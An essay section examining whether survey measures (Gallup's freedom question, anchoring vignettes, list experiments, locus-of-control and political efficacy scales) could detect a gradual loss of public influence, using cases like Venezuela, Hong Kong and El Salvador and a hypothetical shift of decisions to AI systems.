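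Venezuelans lost political rights over several years while the economy collapsed. Freedom House downgraded the country to Not Free after the government and the courts had curtailed the powers of an opposition-controlled legislature. Freedom House's *Venezuela* gave the country 11 of the 40 points for political rights at the time of the downgrade. The score was 3 in *Freedom in the World 2019* (2019) and 0 in *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026).

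The evidence about how Venezuelans felt comes from other questions in the Gallup poll, so it tests the freedom item only indirectly. Gallup found that by 2016 Venezuelans' ratings of their lives had fallen further and faster than any other country's in a decade, and that for the first time more of them were suffering than thriving. In late 2018, only 15% were satisfied with the availability of good healthcare. A fall in the freedom item would be unsurprising in these conditions, but nobody could tell whether people felt less free because they had lost their legislature or because they had lost access to medicine.

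A question about elections is less ambiguous. Gallup (2024) reported that 26% of Venezuelans were confident in 2023 that their elections were honest, compared with a median of 38% across Latin America. The difference is in the right direction but smaller than one might expect for a country with almost no political rights left.

Hong Kong is a closer match for relative disempowerment, because its people lost political power while the city stayed rich. Beijing imposed a National Security Law in June 2020. In July the city's leader postponed legislative elections by a year, and in November Beijing let the Hong Kong government remove lawmakers without court review, according to Freedom House's *Hong Kong*. After the law came into force, Freedom House gave the territory 10 of 40 points for political rights but 33 of 60 for civil liberties.

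Hong Kong pollsters asked residents about the city rather than their own lives. In early July 2020, 1,001 residents gave its freedom, democracy and rule of law average ratings below 5 out of 10, according to the Hong Kong Public Opinion Research Institute's *POP releases the latest social and freedom indicators* (2020).

In August 2019, a local think tank, Path of Democracy (2019), asked a similar number of people how far they agreed that Hong Kong still had independent legislative powers. They averaged 3.65 on a scale from 1 to 7. The average appears to have fallen to 3.31 in the think tank's *Survey Report for CIOT 9th Survey* (2020) and to 3.26 in its *Survey Report for CIOT 10th Survey* (2020). In those two surveys, agreement that Hong Kong people had kept their original way of life stayed level, at 3.72 and then 3.75.

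Neither score is high, but residents seem to have judged the legislature separately from ordinary life and lowered their rating of it first. Most of the fall came after months of protest in 2019, before the new law. Someone who gave the legislature a 2 could still have truthfully told Gallup that she was satisfied with her freedom to choose a job or a flat.

### Slow losses

In El Salvador, people's everyday lives improved as the checks on their government disappeared. The BTI, an index of political change from Germany's Bertelsmann Foundation, reports that loyalists of President Nayib Bukele dominate congress and the courts. The government declared a state of exception in March 2022 to fight criminal gangs, and has since jailed more than 84,000 suspects. In 2023 the legislature approved mass trials for people arrested under the state of exception, according to Freedom House's *El Salvador*.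 Bukele won a second term in 2024 with nearly 85% of the vote, despite a constitutional ban on consecutive terms. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2025* (2025) calls the election flawed.

Salvadorans' answers moved in the opposite direction from their actual freedom. The World Justice Project's *The Rule of Law* describes two regional surveys, the AmericasBarometer and Latinobarómetro, in which people's views of government accountability, fundamental freedoms and security all improved. These questions are not the freedom item, but the results are in one respect more worrying, because accountability is a matter of institutions and asking about it still didn't help detect the loss of freedom.

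Many of these people may have been right about their own lives. Gangs had extorted money from shopkeepers and controlled who could enter some neighbourhoods, and the murder rate has fallen sharply. A shopkeeper who can now cross the street to see her sister has more freedom than before. But the survey misses people who were arrested by mistake and have lost nearly all their freedom, because interviewers don't visit them in prison. Some of those who do answer may also be afraid to complain.

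If most voters in El Salvador wanted Bukele to have these powers, the outcome followed their wishes, and by the counterfactual definition they had influence over it. But they may have lost the ability to get a different result next time. Like the woman with the AI system, they won't find out how much influence they have kept until they want something the government does not.

The freedom item did not detect the loss of freedom in Serbia or Georgia. Freedom House downgraded Serbia from Free to Partly Free in 2019, partly because President Aleksandar Vučić had gathered so much power. In 2024, Georgia's parliament passed a law against "foreign influence" that put pressure on independent media and campaign groups, despite huge protests. Yet satisfaction with freedom was 38 points higher in Serbia in 2025 than in 2006, and 34 points higher in Georgia.

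Comparing only two years could hide a peak and a recent decline, and both countries were poorer in 2006. Even so, a person who relied on the item would have concluded that things were going very well, yet hundreds of thousands of Serbians joined protests against corruption in 2024 and 2025. Some of the protesters were presumably satisfied with their freedom to choose what they do with their lives, and exercised that freedom by protesting.

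### Does it matter that the question is about daily life?

Gallup says the mismatches arise partly because its question focuses on day-to-day freedom, and adds that people in highly restricted countries may feel pressure to say they are satisfied. The first explanation fits most of the cases. Afghan women's answers fell furthest because the Taliban restricted their daily lives most, and Serbia's government weakened its rivals without dictating where most people worked or what they wore.

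The answers followed actual freedom less closely during the COVID-19 pandemic. Governments clearly restricted daily life by closing schools and borders and telling people to stay at home. *The Human Freedom Index* (2024), from the Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, records that freedom fell severely worldwide in 2020 and again in 2021, with large declines in freedom of movement, expression and assembly. In 2022 it was still well below its earlier level. Gallup's median nevertheless stayed near 80% throughout.

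Satisfaction with personal freedom in the United States was 85% in 2020, during the pandemic restrictions, and only started to fall afterwards, according to Tuccille, a columnist for *Reason*. It reached a record low of 71% in 2023, when nearly all the restrictions had gone, according to Mahoning Matters' *Happy with your freedom in the US?* Gallup found that women and people under 50 accounted for most of the recent decline. One reason might be the Supreme Court's 2022 ruling that allowed states to ban abortion, but prices were also rising quickly.

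People may reasonably have put up with lockdowns because they thought them necessary or expected them to end soon, and a public that wants a lockdown and gets one has not lost influence. But this means the item can miss even a large loss of daily freedom if people accept the reasons for it. Many of the handovers to AI in accounts of gradual disempowerment also have good reasons, such as cheaper goods or fewer mistakes.

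Gallup's explanation makes the item more credible as a measure of personal life but less useful for detecting a loss of collective influence. A public could lose control of its courts, its budget or its industries without any immediate change in anyone's choice of job or home. Satisfaction would fall only if the loss later reached people's own lives and they objected to it. In Afghanistan, the sharpest drop came nearly two years after the takeover. In Serbia and Georgia, any fall in response was still too small by 2025 to cancel the gains of the previous two decades.

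A fall in the item is not much easier to interpret, because Greece, France and Canada all had large falls without anything like the political losses in Afghanistan or Venezuela. Steady satisfaction is little evidence for or against a slow, institutional loss (its likelihood ratio is close to 1). A collapse like the one among Afghan women would be strong evidence that something had gone badly wrong, but in Afghanistan this was already obvious without a survey.

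## Why might people with little say report that they are free?

More than 90% of people in Vietnam and Cambodia say they are satisfied with their freedom, although outside assessors give both countries very low scores. Some of them are surely right about their own daily lives. But a person with little power might give a high answer because she uses the words on the scale more generously than people elsewhere, because she has stopped wanting what she can't have, or because she is afraid to tell an interviewer the truth. Researchers have looked for evidence of all three explanations, mostly by asking people about government.

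### Low standards

People rate their health against their own idea of good health, and those ideas vary. Amartya Sen noticed that people in Kerala live longer than people in any other Indian state but also report by far the most illness. People in Bihar, where lives are short and medical care is poor, report the least, and Americans report more than Keralans. Ranked by these reports, Bihar would be the healthiest of the three.

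In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (2004), King, Murray and colleagues quote Sen's example and look for the same problem in answers about political power. In 2002, interviewers for the World Health Organization asked 430 people in two Chinese provinces and 551 in three Mexican ones how much say they had "in getting the government to address issues" that interested them. The possible answers were "no say at all", "little say", "some say", "a lot of say" and "unlimited say".

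The interviewers then described five invented people, none of whom has clean drinking water, and asked the same question about each. These short descriptions are called anchoring vignettes, and respondents rate the people in them on the same scale as themselves. The last column of the table gives King and colleagues' estimate of how much say each person has, in standard deviations, based on everyone's ratings.

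| Person | Situation | Estimated say |
|---|---|---|
| Alison | She and her neighbours support an opposition candidate who promises to fix the water and looks likely to win | 1.284 |
| Imelda | She and her neighbours are collecting signatures to present to every party before an election | 1.196 |
| Jane | An opposition party promises to fix the water, but the government is certain to win | 0.845 |
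| Toshiro | Local leaders could act, but say industrial development matters more | 0.795 |
| Moses | He can't vote, thinks nobody in government cares, and suffers in silence | 0.621 |

Moses has the same amount of say no matter which respondent reads about him. If one respondent gives him "no say at all" and another gives him "a lot of say", they must be using the scale differently, and researchers can use that difference to adjust their answers about themselves.

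Before the adjustment, the Chinese respondents reported more say than the Mexicans, by 0.670 standard deviations after King and colleagues controlled for age, sex and years of education. This was hard to believe, because Mexican voters had recently removed the party that had ruled them for decades, in an election that foreign observers watched closely, and nothing like it had happened in China. After the adjustment, the Chinese respondents were 0.364 standard deviations below the Mexicans, a little more than half the distance between Moses and Alison.

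The ranking changed because the Chinese respondents had lower standards for every answer on the scale. For example, the dividing line between "no say at all" and "little say" was about one standard deviation lower in China.

King and colleagues also describe a simpler adjustment, done by hand, that replaces each respondent's answer with her position among the people in the vignettes. Five vignettes give eleven positions: 1 is below Moses, 2 is level with him, 3 is between Moses and Toshiro, and so on up to 11, above Alison.

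A respondent might say that she has "some say", the middle of the five answers, and that Moses has "a lot of say". If she rates nobody else below Moses, she has placed herself below everyone she rated, so her adjusted score is 1, the lowest possible. Another respondent might give herself "little say", Moses "no say at all", Toshiro "little say" and the others more. She is level with Toshiro, so her adjusted score is 4. The first respondent reported more say than the second, but her adjusted score is much lower.

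The first respondent is not a freak case. Of the Chinese respondents, 40% rated themselves below Moses.

### When the correction fails

The method depends on two assumptions. Response consistency means each person uses the scale the same way for herself as for the people in the vignettes. It fails if, for example, people who feel inferior to the characters demand more of themselves before claiming "a lot of say". Vignette equivalence means everybody understands a vignette as describing the same amount of the same thing. It fails if some readers think of having a say through elections, as King and colleagues intended, and others through personal connections.

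*Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), a guide to the method, shows why the first assumption need not hold exactly. Suppose a person's actual level of say is A, her distortion when rating herself is s, and her distortion when rating other people is v. Her raw answer is A + s, and the correction subtracts v, leaving A + (s − v). If the two distortions are equal, they cancel. If they differ, the correction still helps as long as the difference between them is smaller than s. The guide argues that it usually will be, because the same person with the same habits answers both questions.

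The 40% figure raises doubts about the Chinese data, though. Moses has no vote and believes that no official cares about his problem, so it is hard to see how anyone could have less say than he does. Perhaps many respondents judged themselves more harshly than they judged Moses, or saw hope in his story that its writers had not intended. Fear of the authorities is unlikely to explain the figure, because frightened respondents would exaggerate their own say and so rate themselves above Moses.

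The correction moved the Chinese respondents down by 1.034 standard deviations relative to the Mexicans, from +0.670 to −0.364. If failures in the assumptions caused slightly more than a third of that shift, the two countries would be level. The finding that Chinese respondents used the scale more generously would still hold, but the reversal would not.

King and colleagues tested the method on eyesight because it can be checked against an independent measure, and no such measure exists for political say. They asked people in China and Slovakia how much difficulty they had recognising someone across a road, and gave half of them an eye-chart test, which showed that the Chinese respondents had clearly worse sight. The self-ratings showed no difference (0.013 standard deviations), while the ratings corrected by the method showed the Chinese respondents with worse sight by 0.463.

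Later tests of health vignettes were less encouraging. More than 52,000 respondents in ten countries seemed to use the scale in much the same way for themselves and for others, but people in different countries and social groups disagreed about how ill the characters in the vignettes were. When researchers ranked six countries by the distance vision of their older residents, correcting the self-ratings with vignettes did not change the order. Ghana ranked fifth both before and after the correction but first in eye tests, so a correction can leave a large error in place.

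Some researchers now use vignettes more modestly, to find out which countries' survey answers cannot be compared. *Anchoring vignettes as a diagnostic tool for cross-national incomparability of survey measures* applies this approach to left–right politics in nine European countries and to earlier vignette surveys about political efficacy and democracy.

### Does dictatorship lower people's standards?

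The China–Mexico comparison covers only two countries, so it can't show whether low standards are related to the political system. Zhou (2024), in *Do people in authoritarian countries have lower standards when evaluating their governments?*, used vignettes in an online survey in China, Vietnam, Russia, Mexico and the United States. People in the authoritarian countries applied lower standards when judging how much they trusted their government and how well it responded to the public. The difference was clearest between full autocracies and full democracies.

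Zhou then surveyed residents of Beijing and Taipei, who share much of their culture and language but live under very different governments. From this survey and a study of Taiwan's economic history, Zhou concluded that fast economic growth was a more likely cause of low standards than authoritarian rule.

If that is right, low standards could appear in a democracy too, if its economy grows quickly enough. The evidence comes from one follow-up survey in two cities, and it concerns judgements of government rather than of personal freedom. But the possibility matters because several accounts of gradual disempowerment predict very fast growth while people lose influence.

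### Wanting less

Vignettes are designed to correct the answers of people who know they have little say but rate it as a lot. Other people might know they have little say, describe it accurately, and not mind. They would tell Gallup that they were satisfied with their freedom, and adjusting the scale would not change their answers, because they would have used it correctly.

Philosophers call a preference adaptive if it has narrowed to match the options a person has. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its example from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and concludes that they are sour. Elster argued that the fox's preference changes without his noticing, unlike that of someone who deliberately trains herself to want less. He also distinguished adaptive preferences from those that come from learning. A woman who has lived in both the city and the countryside, and prefers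 the countryside, will probably still prefer it when a flat in the city becomes available, whereas the fox would probably want the grapes if he could reach them. This suggests testing whether a preference is adaptive by giving people the option they lacked and seeing whether they still don't want it.

Sen found a possible example in a health survey that Indian researchers carried out near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of the widows, although the widows were generally worse off. Sen thought that people deprived for a long time learn to take pleasure in small mercies and to limit their desires to what seems realistic.

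The survey doesn't prove that the widows' desires had changed, because they might have had a lower standard for good health or thought it improper for a widow to complain. The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes something closer to Elster's test in *Women and Human Development* (2000). She visited women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh who were badly malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water. Before a government education programme reached them, they had apparently felt no anger about this, because they knew of no other way to live. Afterwards their circumstances had hardly changed, but they had learned that these could be different, and they petitioned local officials for water, electricity and a health visitor.

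Before the programme, these women would have been puzzled by the story of Moses, who at least wants to do something about his water.

### Content, and in someone else's power

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin used the same idea to attack the popular definition of freedom as being able to do what one wants. Under that definition, a person can become freer by wanting less. Berlin (1969), in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, compares this to treating a wounded leg by cutting it off and then learning to want nothing that requires a leg. The definition also implies that a tyrant frees his subjects if he persuades them to give up their original wishes and embrace the life he has planned for them. Berlin accepts that they may feel free, but calls what the tyrant has created "the very antithesis of political freedom".

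Berlin thought people were most tempted to retreat into themselves when the outside world was cruel or unjust and too many courses of action were blocked. He linked the Stoics' ideal of inner freedom to the fall of the independent Greek democracies, and found a similar retreat in the German states after the Thirty Years' War. He admired the serenity that self-denial can bring, but thought it was a mistake to call self-denial an increase in freedom.

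People can also feel free under someone else's power without giving up any desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a standard example of slaves whose master is generally well-meaning but has the right to treat them more or less as he likes. If he leaves them alone, they may do much of what they want. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, would still call them unfree because their master dominates them.

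Pettit had earlier turned Berlin's argument against him. Berlin argued that a prisoner does not become free by learning to like his cell. Pettit asked why the prisoner should then become free by charming the warden into leaving the door open. In both cases he has made himself more comfortable, but the warden still decides whether he may leave. A defender of Berlin could answer that the open door makes a real difference because the prisoner can walk through it today, whereas liking the cell does not let him out.

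Both sides can be right about what they are measuring. The charming prisoner has an option he would otherwise have lacked, but no security that it will last. A survey that asks about his freedom to choose what he does will record the option. Even if he answers honestly and has high standards, his answer could reveal nothing about the warden.

### The charge of paternalism

Calling a contented person's preferences adaptive can sound dismissive, as if someone with more money or education had decided that she can't really want what she says she wants. The philosopher Uma Narayan made this complaint about Western discussions of veiling. She pointed out that many of the secluded women of the Pirzada community in Delhi disliked the veil and the limits on their schooling, but also valued the respect and standing that came with keeping to the custom. They knew what they were giving up, so an outsider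 who called them victims of their conditioning would have missed most of their reasoning.

Berlin would have shared some of her worry. He warned against rulers who override what people say they want in the name of their "real" selves. He accepted that coercion may sometimes be good for the person coerced, but he rejected the claim that the person has therefore chosen it, which he called a "monstrous impersonation".

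This is consistent with what Berlin wrote about the tyrant. He could say that the subjects were unfree without discovering their true wishes, because he only had to look at what they could do if they wished otherwise. The same reasoning applies to the use of surveys to study influence. A researcher can say that a woman's satisfaction is poor evidence of her power without saying that she is wrong to be satisfied, or that anybody should make her live differently.

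The philosopher Serene Khader offers another reply in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). She would treat a suspicious preference as a reason to talk with the person about what she wants and why, rather than to decide for her. This is a good rule for aid workers, but it is harder to follow in a poll of 1,000 strangers. Interviewers could at least ask a few of them what they meant by their answers.

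Neither reply is a complete defence. Researchers who choose which options to examine are already judging what matters, and they may worry that respondents lack options those respondents have considered and don't value. As Narayan's example shows, people who accept a restriction may have noticed it.

### Fear of answering truthfully

Some people say they are free because it seems dangerous to say they aren't. Asking whether they are afraid doesn't help much, since they may be afraid to answer that too. Zhou lists this kind of lying among the existing explanations for why people in authoritarian countries praise their governments.

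Researchers use list experiments to estimate how common it is for people to hide their opinions in surveys. They divide respondents into two groups at random. One group sees a list of harmless statements, such as "I own a bicycle", and the other sees the same list with one sensitive statement added. Respondents say only how many of the statements are true, so an interviewer can't tell whether any one person agrees with the sensitive statement, unless that person says that none or all of them are true.

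Suppose that 1,000 people see three harmless statements and say that 1.8 of them are true, on average. Another 1,000 people see the same three plus "I am satisfied with my freedom", and their average is 2.4. Because people are assigned to the groups at random, the groups are otherwise alike, and the difference of 0.6 means that about 60% of people are satisfied. If 80% say they are satisfied when asked directly, about 20% of the population are hiding their dissatisfaction. The method needs large samples because the harmless statements add noise. With groups of this size, the margin of error would typically be about ±8 points, compared with about ±3 for a direct question to 1,000 people.

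Estimates of how much fear distorts survey answers vary a great deal. In an online survey in China, Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg (2019) found that support for the government was between 24.5 and 26.5 percentage points lower in four list experiments than when they asked directly. Timothy Frye and colleagues, in *Is Putin's Popularity Real?* (2017), found much less concealment in Russia. Their list experiments from early 2015 showed support for President Vladimir Putin at about 80%, within ten points of the result from direct questions.

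From 2020 onwards, Frye's group repeated the work and found that the gap had grown to between 10 and 20 points. But they also ran the experiment with political figures whom people had no reason to fear discussing, and measured support for them fell too. People seem to undercount when a list gets longer. Some of the apparent fear may therefore come from the method, and the Chinese figure could be too high for the same reason.

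These experiments measure support for leaders and governments. Fear may distort answers about personal freedom less, although in a police state, saying "I am not satisfied with my freedom" is a political statement. If 90% of people in a country say they are satisfied with their freedom, subtracting 25 points for fear would still leave about two thirds satisfied, so fear alone is unlikely to explain the highest scores on the freedom question.

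### If influence passed slowly to helpful machines

Fear would probably matter least, because in most accounts of gradual disempowerment nobody punishes people for complaining, at least until very late. Someone might still hold back if an AI system conducted the interview and she thought it shared her answers with the system that decides her benefits. Researchers could check for that with a list experiment.

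People's wants could shrink for a different reason than the one Berlin described. His Stoics withdrew because the world had blocked what they wanted. Helpful machines would mostly give people what they wanted, but the wish to decide things for oneself might fade from lack of use, and people who grew up after the change might never form it. Elster's test would still be worth trying on them. Researchers could offer a random group a real power to overrule the machines, explain how it works, and see whether people use it and object when it ends. If they showed no interest, that would be some evidence that they had lost nothing they valued, though they would have less influence either way.

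Standards seem the most likely to slip, particularly if Zhou is right about growth. People who get richer every year might come to call a yearly consultation "a lot of say", when their parents would have called it "little say". Survey organisations could detect this by using the same vignettes for decades.

A vignette might read: "Rosa's city lets an AI system plan the bus routes. Residents voted against last year's plan, and the system moved two of the nine routes they complained about." In 2027, a respondent says that she has "a lot of say" over decisions in her own city and that Rosa has "some say". In 2037, she says that they both have "a lot of say". She now rates herself level with Rosa instead of above her. A survey without the vignette would have missed this drop because her answer about herself did not change.

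Adding three vignettes to a survey takes about as much interview time as one extra question if each vignette goes to a third of respondents, according to *Anchoring Vignettes*. The guide also advises writing about a named person instead of asking respondents to imagine themselves in a situation, because people tend to answer such questions superstitiously or with too much optimism. A vignette about "Rosa's city" would therefore work better than one that begins "Suppose an AI system ran your city".

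The vignettes would have to describe results as well as procedures. If Rosa's story described only the residents' chance to vote on the plan, readers in 2027 might assume that the vote counted, while readers in 2037 might know from experience that such votes change nothing. The two groups would then be rating different situations, and vignette equivalence would fail.

Answers about satisfaction are harder to correct with vignettes. A vignette can specify how much say Rosa has, but her satisfaction depends on what she wants. If the vignette also described her as satisfied, respondents would have nothing left to judge.

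A more basic problem, which better writing would not solve, is that King and colleagues' statistical model assumes people perceive their own level of say correctly on average and go wrong only when they turn that perception into an answer. This assumption is reasonable for someone who knows that she can't vote, but much less so for someone whose influence depends on how a machine would have responded to a wish she never had.

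The woman who lets an AI system handle her savings and her flat could read two vignettes, one about a person whose system follows her wishes and one about a person whose system follows a fixed plan that happens to suit her. She would easily see that the first person has more influence over her life. But she doesn't know which of them she resembles, so she would probably rate her own influence as equal to the first person's, and using the vignettes to correct her answer would leave it as high as before.

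## Would locus-of-control scales or questions about political say do better?

The freedom item measures how satisfied people are, so a contented person with little power can honestly give a high answer. Some older questions leave satisfaction out. Locus-of-control scales measure what people think causes the events in their lives, and questions about external political efficacy measure how responsive they think government is to people like them. American researchers have used both for more than half a century, long enough to see what changes the answers.

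### How the scales work

Julian Rotter's 1966 questionnaire has 29 pairs of statements, six of which are there only to disguise its purpose. In each of the other 23, one statement attributes events to a person's own actions, and the other, the external one, attributes them to luck, fate or other people. Respondents get a point for each external statement they choose, so scores run from 0 to 23.

The locus-of-control score mixes very different beliefs. One pair of statements is about whether exams are fair, and another is about whether ordinary citizens can influence the government or a few powerful people run the world. A student who blames unfair exams and a voter who distrusts Congress can get the same score.

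In the early 1970s another American psychologist, Hanna Levenson, split the external side in two. She reasoned that people who think chance controls their lives differ from people who think powerful others do, because one can try to persuade or resist other people. Her questionnaire has eight statements about internal control, eight about powerful others and eight about chance. Respondents rate each statement from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree), and 24 is added to the total for each set to give a score from 0 to 48. The powerful-others score is the most relevant to human influence, because it measures how far people think someone else decides what happens to them.

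Household panels need a shorter scale, and several use statements that the sociologists Leonard Pearlin and Carmi Schooler published in 1978 to measure mastery, the sense of being in charge of one's life. *Two Economists' Musings on the Stability of Locus of Control* (Cobb-Clark and Schurer, 2011) describes the Australian version, in which respondents rate seven statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Five are external, such as "Sometimes I feel that I'm being pushed around in life", and two are internal, such as "What happens to me in the future mostly depends on me". Cobb-Clark and Schurer add up the five external ratings, subtract the two internal ones and add 16, for a score between 7 (most internal) and 49 (most external). The average answers give a score of about 18.5, well towards the internal end.

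All these scales measure a person's general expectation of control rather than how much power the person has. People form this expectation over years of experience and carry it into new situations. A carpenter who has found for thirty years that careful work brings good results will probably agree that his future depends mostly on him, even in the week a company he has never heard of buys his employer and decides to close the workshop. Answers also reflect temperament, since locus of control is related to emotional stability.

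### Adults hardly change

Cobb-Clark and Schurer used the seven statements to measure how much people's sense of control changes. Their data came from a national survey that interviews the same Australian households every year. In 2003, 11,501 people rated the statements, and 9,728 of them did so again in 2004 and 8,351 in 2007.

Over the four years, the average change was almost exactly zero. Individual changes had a standard deviation of 7.5 points, or about one point per statement, but much of that was probably noise. The correlation between people's earlier and later scores was 0.61 after one year and still 0.52 after four. It would have dropped much further if their beliefs had been steadily drifting.

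Cobb-Clark and Schurer then checked whether the changes followed any of 19 kinds of life event, including promotion, redundancy, serious illness and the death of a spouse or child. Most had no detectable effect, and none shifted the score by more than about 0.2 standard deviations. Men whose finances had become much worse became more external by 0.18 standard deviations. People who had been out of work for at least three years did not become significantly more external, but there were few of them, so the analysis could have missed a moderate effect. The clearest exception was a group of 23 women with an extreme run of job and income losses, who became more external by 0.39 standard deviations.

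This is discouraging for anyone who wants to detect a slow loss of influence. The sample of more than 8,000 people, each interviewed twice, was large enough to distinguish an average shift of only 0.2 points from chance. But redundancy takes away much of a person's control over their own life, and it barely changed the answers. A loss of influence over the national budget, which most people would never notice directly, would presumably change them even less.

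The scales do respond to some changes. In an experiment that Cobb-Clark and Schurer describe, some welfare recipients received a tax credit for working, and those who worked longer hours as a result came to feel more in control. The Australian average may also have stayed level because Australians as a whole neither gained nor lost much power between 2003 and 2007, in which case it was accurate.

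A society's average sense of control could change even if each adult's stays stable. The changes Cobb-Clark and Schurer found were mostly among the young and the very old. If people settle their expectations early in life, a loss of influence might show up mainly in those who grow up after it, while their parents answer as before. The national average would then move only as one generation replaced another, perhaps decades too late to be useful as a warning.

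### American students, 1960 to 2002

Twenge, Zhang and Im (2004), in *It's Beyond My Control*, reported a change between generations. They used cross-temporal meta-analysis, a method that Twenge and Campbell (2008) later applied to many other traits. Researchers collect old studies that gave the same questionnaire to different people of the same age in different years, and check whether the average score rises or falls with the date. Twenge and colleagues found 97 samples of college students (18,310 people) and 41 samples of children aged 9 to 14 (6,554 people).

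Both groups became more external, by about 0.80 standard deviations between 1960 and 2002. The average student in 2002 was more external than 80% of students in the early 1960s. This shift equals roughly three more external choices out of 23 on Rotter's questionnaire, and is about four times the largest effect of any single life event in the Australian data.

It is hard to name a loss of power that would explain this. In those four decades Congress outlawed racial discrimination at work and at the polls, 18-year-olds gained the vote, and women entered professions that had largely excluded them. Young Americans may have lost some control in other ways, for example as secure factory jobs disappeared, but nobody has shown that they lost enough to explain such a large shift.

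Twenge and colleagues attribute the shift to alienation. They think young people became more cynical and individualistic, and more inclined to take credit for their successes while blaming others for their failures. Another explanation is that colleges began to admit a wider range of students, but that would not explain the shift among children. A third is that distrust of government after the Vietnam War and Watergate changed students' answers to Rotter's political pairs, even though they felt as much in charge of their own lives as ever. This can't fully explain the shift either, because the children answered a different questionnaire, mostly about school, luck and parents.

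Later evidence casts doubt on how widespread the change was. Kali Trzesniewski and Brent Donnellan (2010) analysed surveys of more than 470,000 American high-school seniors between 1976 and 2006 and found little meaningful change in locus of control. Their samples were designed to represent the country, whereas Twenge and colleagues relied on whichever students and children earlier researchers had recruited, often for dissertations. But Trzesniewski and Donnellan's data come from a few short questions and start in 1976, so they don't rule out a rise in the 1960s and early 1970s.

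An example from the 1970s is even stronger evidence against reading a rise in external scores as a loss of power. Cobb-Clark and Schurer report that in a national survey that followed American men and women through the decade, men's scores stayed fairly stable, while women's became more external by just under one standard deviation between 1969 and 1978. Women were gaining legal rights and jobs in those years. Perhaps, as more of them looked for work and promotion, they ran into obstacles they'd had no reason to notice before. If so, their answers became more accurate as their position improved.

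If scores rise by another 0.8 standard deviations by the 2060s, some people will say that AI caused it. They may be right, but a similar rise has apparently happened once before, without AI and without any loss of power that people agree on.

### Seventy years of feeling unheard

Questions about political say at least mention the government. *Political Efficacy* (Arzheimer, 2008) traces them to a University of Michigan group that had no overarching theory but thought the questions interesting and relevant. Political scientists later split the questions into those measuring external efficacy (whether respondents think the system responds) and those measuring internal efficacy (whether respondents feel able to understand and take part in politics).

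External efficacy has fallen sharply in the American National Election Studies. In *Public opinion trends in American society*, Druckman, Brocheux and colleagues (2026) combined responses to two statements, that people like the respondent have no say in what the government does and that public officials don't care what such people think. Scores range from 0 (full agreement with both statements) to 100 (full rejection of both). The average was 68 in 1952, 47 in 2000 and 22 in 2024.

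Americans' reports about their own lives changed much less. When people compared their family's income with the average on a five-point scale, the mean answer was 2.92 in both 1972 and 2024. Happiness fell from 2.19 to 2.03 on a three-point scale between 2018 and 2024, which Druckman and colleagues call a minor shift. So people can feel shut out of government while their private lives seem much the same, which is roughly what one would expect under relative disempowerment. The efficacy questions record this feeling when questions about personal welfare do not.

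The exact size of the fall is uncertain. The survey's designers have changed the wording slightly and added answer options, and they began interviewing some people online in 2012. The response rate for face-to-face interviews also fell, from 70% in 1976 to 33% in 2024. Druckman and colleagues found the same general trends when they used only face-to-face interviews, so the decline is probably real even if the figures are not strictly comparable.

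Even if there was a real decline in people's feeling of having a say, they may not have lost any actual say. In 1952, when the average was highest, Southern states were keeping most of their Black citizens from voting. Black respondents used to report less efficacy than white respondents. That gap has since closed, but it must have done so mainly because white respondents came to report less efficacy. This survey can't show whether policy has become less responsive to the public since 1952, which would have to be checked against records of policy.

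The pattern among graduates suggests that the answers partly reflect people's position in society. Just the Social Facts (2021), a sociology blog, reports that in the early years more than 90% of people with a college degree rejected the statement that they had no say. Efficacy has since declined among both graduates and non-graduates, but apparently faster among graduates. In 1952 graduates were a small elite who had often been to college with the people running the country. Now more than a third of American adults have a degree, and a typical graduate has no such connections. Some of the decline among graduates may therefore be an accurate response to having less influence.

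Comparisons between countries are less encouraging. In 2018 and 2019, interviewers for the AmericasBarometer asked 31,050 people how far they agreed that those who govern are interested in what people like them think. Cassell (2021), in *Representation in the Americas*, counted answers of 5, 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale as agreement. By that measure the United States came last, at 23.9%. Nicaragua was third highest at 42.5%, slightly above Canada, although President Daniel Ortega had won re-election in 2016 amid claims of fraud. Fear may have raised the Nicaraguan figure, and so may more generous standards, which anchoring vignettes can partly correct. Even so, no one could have inferred from these answers that Americans could remove their president and Nicaraguans probably could not.

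### When one's own side wins

Mexico had the highest score in the AmericasBarometer, at 51%, shortly after it elected a popular new president. Cassell suggests that recent elections raised the scores in several countries, perhaps because many respondents' preferred candidates had just won. People who strongly approved of their president were also more likely to think that politicians listened to them.

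Interviews with the same people before and after an election give better evidence. Banducci and Karp (2003), in *How Elections Change the Way Citizens View the Political System*, used such surveys from the United States, Britain and New Zealand. After the 1996 American election, the share of people who said they had no say in government was 15 percentage points lower than in the last interviews before it, even though Bill Clinton had kept the presidency and the Republicans had kept Congress. Compared with before the election, 32% of people reported more say, 24% less and 44% the same. Banducci and Karp found that support for a winning party helped to explain these changes, as did people's views of the economy and the attention they paid to serious news.

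The effect extends to questions that never mention politics. Stavrova's *Trajectories of Psychological Outcomes During the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election* (2026) followed 623 Americans from three weeks before the vote to sixteen weeks after it. In each of seven surveys, they rated two statements about personal control, "I feel that other people determine most of what happens to me" and "I have little control over the things that happen to me". Both are close to statements in a widely used 12-item scale, reproduced in full in SPARQtools' *Sense of Control*, and the first would fit well among Levenson's statements about powerful others.

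Before the election, Donald Trump's voters and other voters reported almost the same amount of personal control (the correlation between voting for Trump and feeling in control was 0.08). Within hours of the result, the correlation had risen to 0.30, because his supporters felt more in control and his opponents less. It was still 0.18 sixteen weeks later. Stavrova's estimated trends imply that the losing side's sense of control fell by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Hardly any event in a person's own life had an effect that large in the Australian study, though Stavrova's participants answered within days of the shock and the Australians often answered years after theirs.

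Elections are supposed to change who has power, so the winners may be right to feel they have more. A government may well pay more attention to its own supporters, which would give "people like me" more say while their party is in office. But the winners' votes counted for no more than the losers' votes. Enough people on either side could have changed the result by voting differently, and the count did not alter that. Part of the winners' new confidence comes from expecting to get what they want, which can happen without any influence, as when a farmer hopes for rain and gets it.

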